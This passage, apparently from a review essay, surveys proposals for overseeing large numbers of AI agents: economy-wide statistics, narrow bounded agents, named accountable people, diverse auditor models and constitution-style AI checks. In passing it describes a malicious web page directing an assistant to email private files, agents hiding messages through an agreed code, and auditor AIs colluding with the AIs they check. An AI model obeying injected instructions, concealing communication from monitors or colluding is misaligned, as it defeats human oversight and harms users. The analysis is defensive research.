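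Kulveit and colleagues also want statistics on the whole economy, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AIs and the amount that AIs spend without supervision. With these statistics, people could notice that they were losing influence even if nobody understood the individual decisions. The statistics could be abused in the same way as Christiano's crime statistics, since a company could have an employee approve every decision without reading it.

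Another approach is to build large systems from agents with deliberately narrow abilities and permissions, as Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*. Readable interfaces would connect the agents and specify what each may receive, what it may return and what it must record. For example, if a single office assistant can read private files, browse the web and send emails, a malicious web page could instruct it to email the files to a stranger. The attack becomes much harder if these jobs are split among three agents and the one that browses can pass on only a short answer in a fixed format. When something goes wrong, an inspector can find out which agent or connection was at fault.

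Hyland and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to using narrow agents. Such a system gets less general ability from the same amount of computing, and its agents spend time coordinating. Some jobs, such as open-ended scientific research, may not divide cleanly. The skills that make an agent useful can also make it dangerous, so removing the danger may also remove the usefulness. A single powerful agent that hands out all the work can become what the design was supposed to avoid, so Hyland and colleagues want to limit that agent too.

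They also concede that a group of simple agents can be harder to predict than a single model, but they argue that inspectors can read messages between agents more easily than the numbers inside a neural network. That is true as long as the messages mean what they appear to mean. Agents with a reason to hide something could agree on a code, so their messages need to be restricted to a fixed vocabulary or monitored for unusual patterns.

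The paper argues for the design but does not test it. Qi and colleagues' market for agents provides a little indirect evidence, because its specialists performed about as well as a generalist. But that experiment measured how well the agents answered questions, not whether a person could have caught a bad answer.

Named responsibility has better experimental support, which comes from Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments on software teams with safety leads. But each team was small and had one set of goals, so the result is weak evidence about an economy whose agents have thousands of owners.

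In such an economy, the responsible party would have to be a person or company that a court could punish. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A firm could appoint an employee to answer for its 10,000 agents, but if that employee could not follow what the agents were doing, the firm would only have chosen somebody to blame. The job makes sense only if the employee can stop the agents, and stopping them costs money. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to those that don't, so the duty to appoint such a person would probably have to apply to every competitor.

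Responsibility is also hard to assign when no single agent causes the harm. In Critch's story, each firm makes sensible trades, but together the trades cause damage. A law could make all the firms share the cost, as members of a clearing house share some losses, but each firm would then pay partly for other firms' behaviour, which it could not control.

### Different models and agents that check each other

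Using a variety of models is the obvious defence against failures that strike every copy at once. It matters most for auditing. Suppose an AI auditor misses 10 per cent of violations. Three auditors with unrelated weaknesses would all miss the same violation only 0.1 per cent of the time. Three copies do much worse if they share blind spots. Let b be the share of violations that every copy misses, and q the chance that a copy misses any other violation by accident. The chance that all k copies miss a violation is

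b + (1 − b) × qᵏ.

If half of the auditor's misses are blind spots, b is 0.05 and q is about 0.053. Three copies then miss 5.01 per cent of violations, and a hundred copies would still miss 5 per cent. A different model would help only where it could detect violations that the first could not, and models from rival companies may share some blind spots because they were trained on much of the same text.

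Johnson's experiment partly tested the value of variety. Mixing models helped when the resource was scarce, but deciding by coin toss helped more, so varied behaviour may matter more than the number of different models.

Variety also makes each model harder to study. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each. A country's inspectors could examine two widely used models in depth but would have much less time for each of 200, though a mistake in one of the 200 would do less damage. A sensible compromise might be to allow only a few models in each critical service but require the auditor to run on a different model from the agents it audits.

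Evans and colleagues go furthest, proposing checks and balances modelled on a constitution. They argue that correcting one AI at a time, as a parent corrects a child, cannot work for billions of agents. Societies manage large numbers of people through roles with known duties, and Evans and colleagues want similar roles for agents. A court, for example, can work with any competent judge because everyone knows what a judge is supposed to do.

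Under this proposal, governments would run AIs with explicit values, such as fairness or due process, to check other AIs. An AI at the labour department could examine whether a company's hiring program disadvantages certain groups. One working for the courts could decide whether another branch's risk scores meet constitutional standards. Companies' AIs could check the government's in return, and people would hold some of the roles throughout. On this view, a financial regulator without such AIs would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to fight collusion between AI trading systems.

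The proposal would deliberately make institutions more complex. If each of 50 agencies had an AI and every AI checked every other, there would be 2,450 checking relationships, counting each direction, and someone would have to settle the disagreements. The AIs could also collude with the ones they check. Hammond and colleagues list this as a danger for safety schemes that set AIs against each other, and copies of one model might collude especially easily.

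Kulveit and colleagues doubt that different parts of society will reliably correct each other. Influence between them can run in either direction, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape public policy and popular attitudes. Relying on one institution to fix another can also overload the first. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, that would solve an economic problem, but citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Checks and balances would be most likely to work if people kept some power that no AI could take over, such as control of the budget or the right to replace the auditors.

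Evans and colleagues report no test of their proposal. In the closest experiments, informal checks were unreliable safeguards, whether peer review in Srinivasan's teams or an AI reviewer's rejections in Vaid's study. Neither experiment gave the checkers a separate owner, a different model or the power to punish, all of which a constitutional design would add. Researchers could test these features by planting known violations in a working population of agents and counting how many the auditors report to a human judge. They could compare auditors that run on the same model as the agents with auditors that don't.
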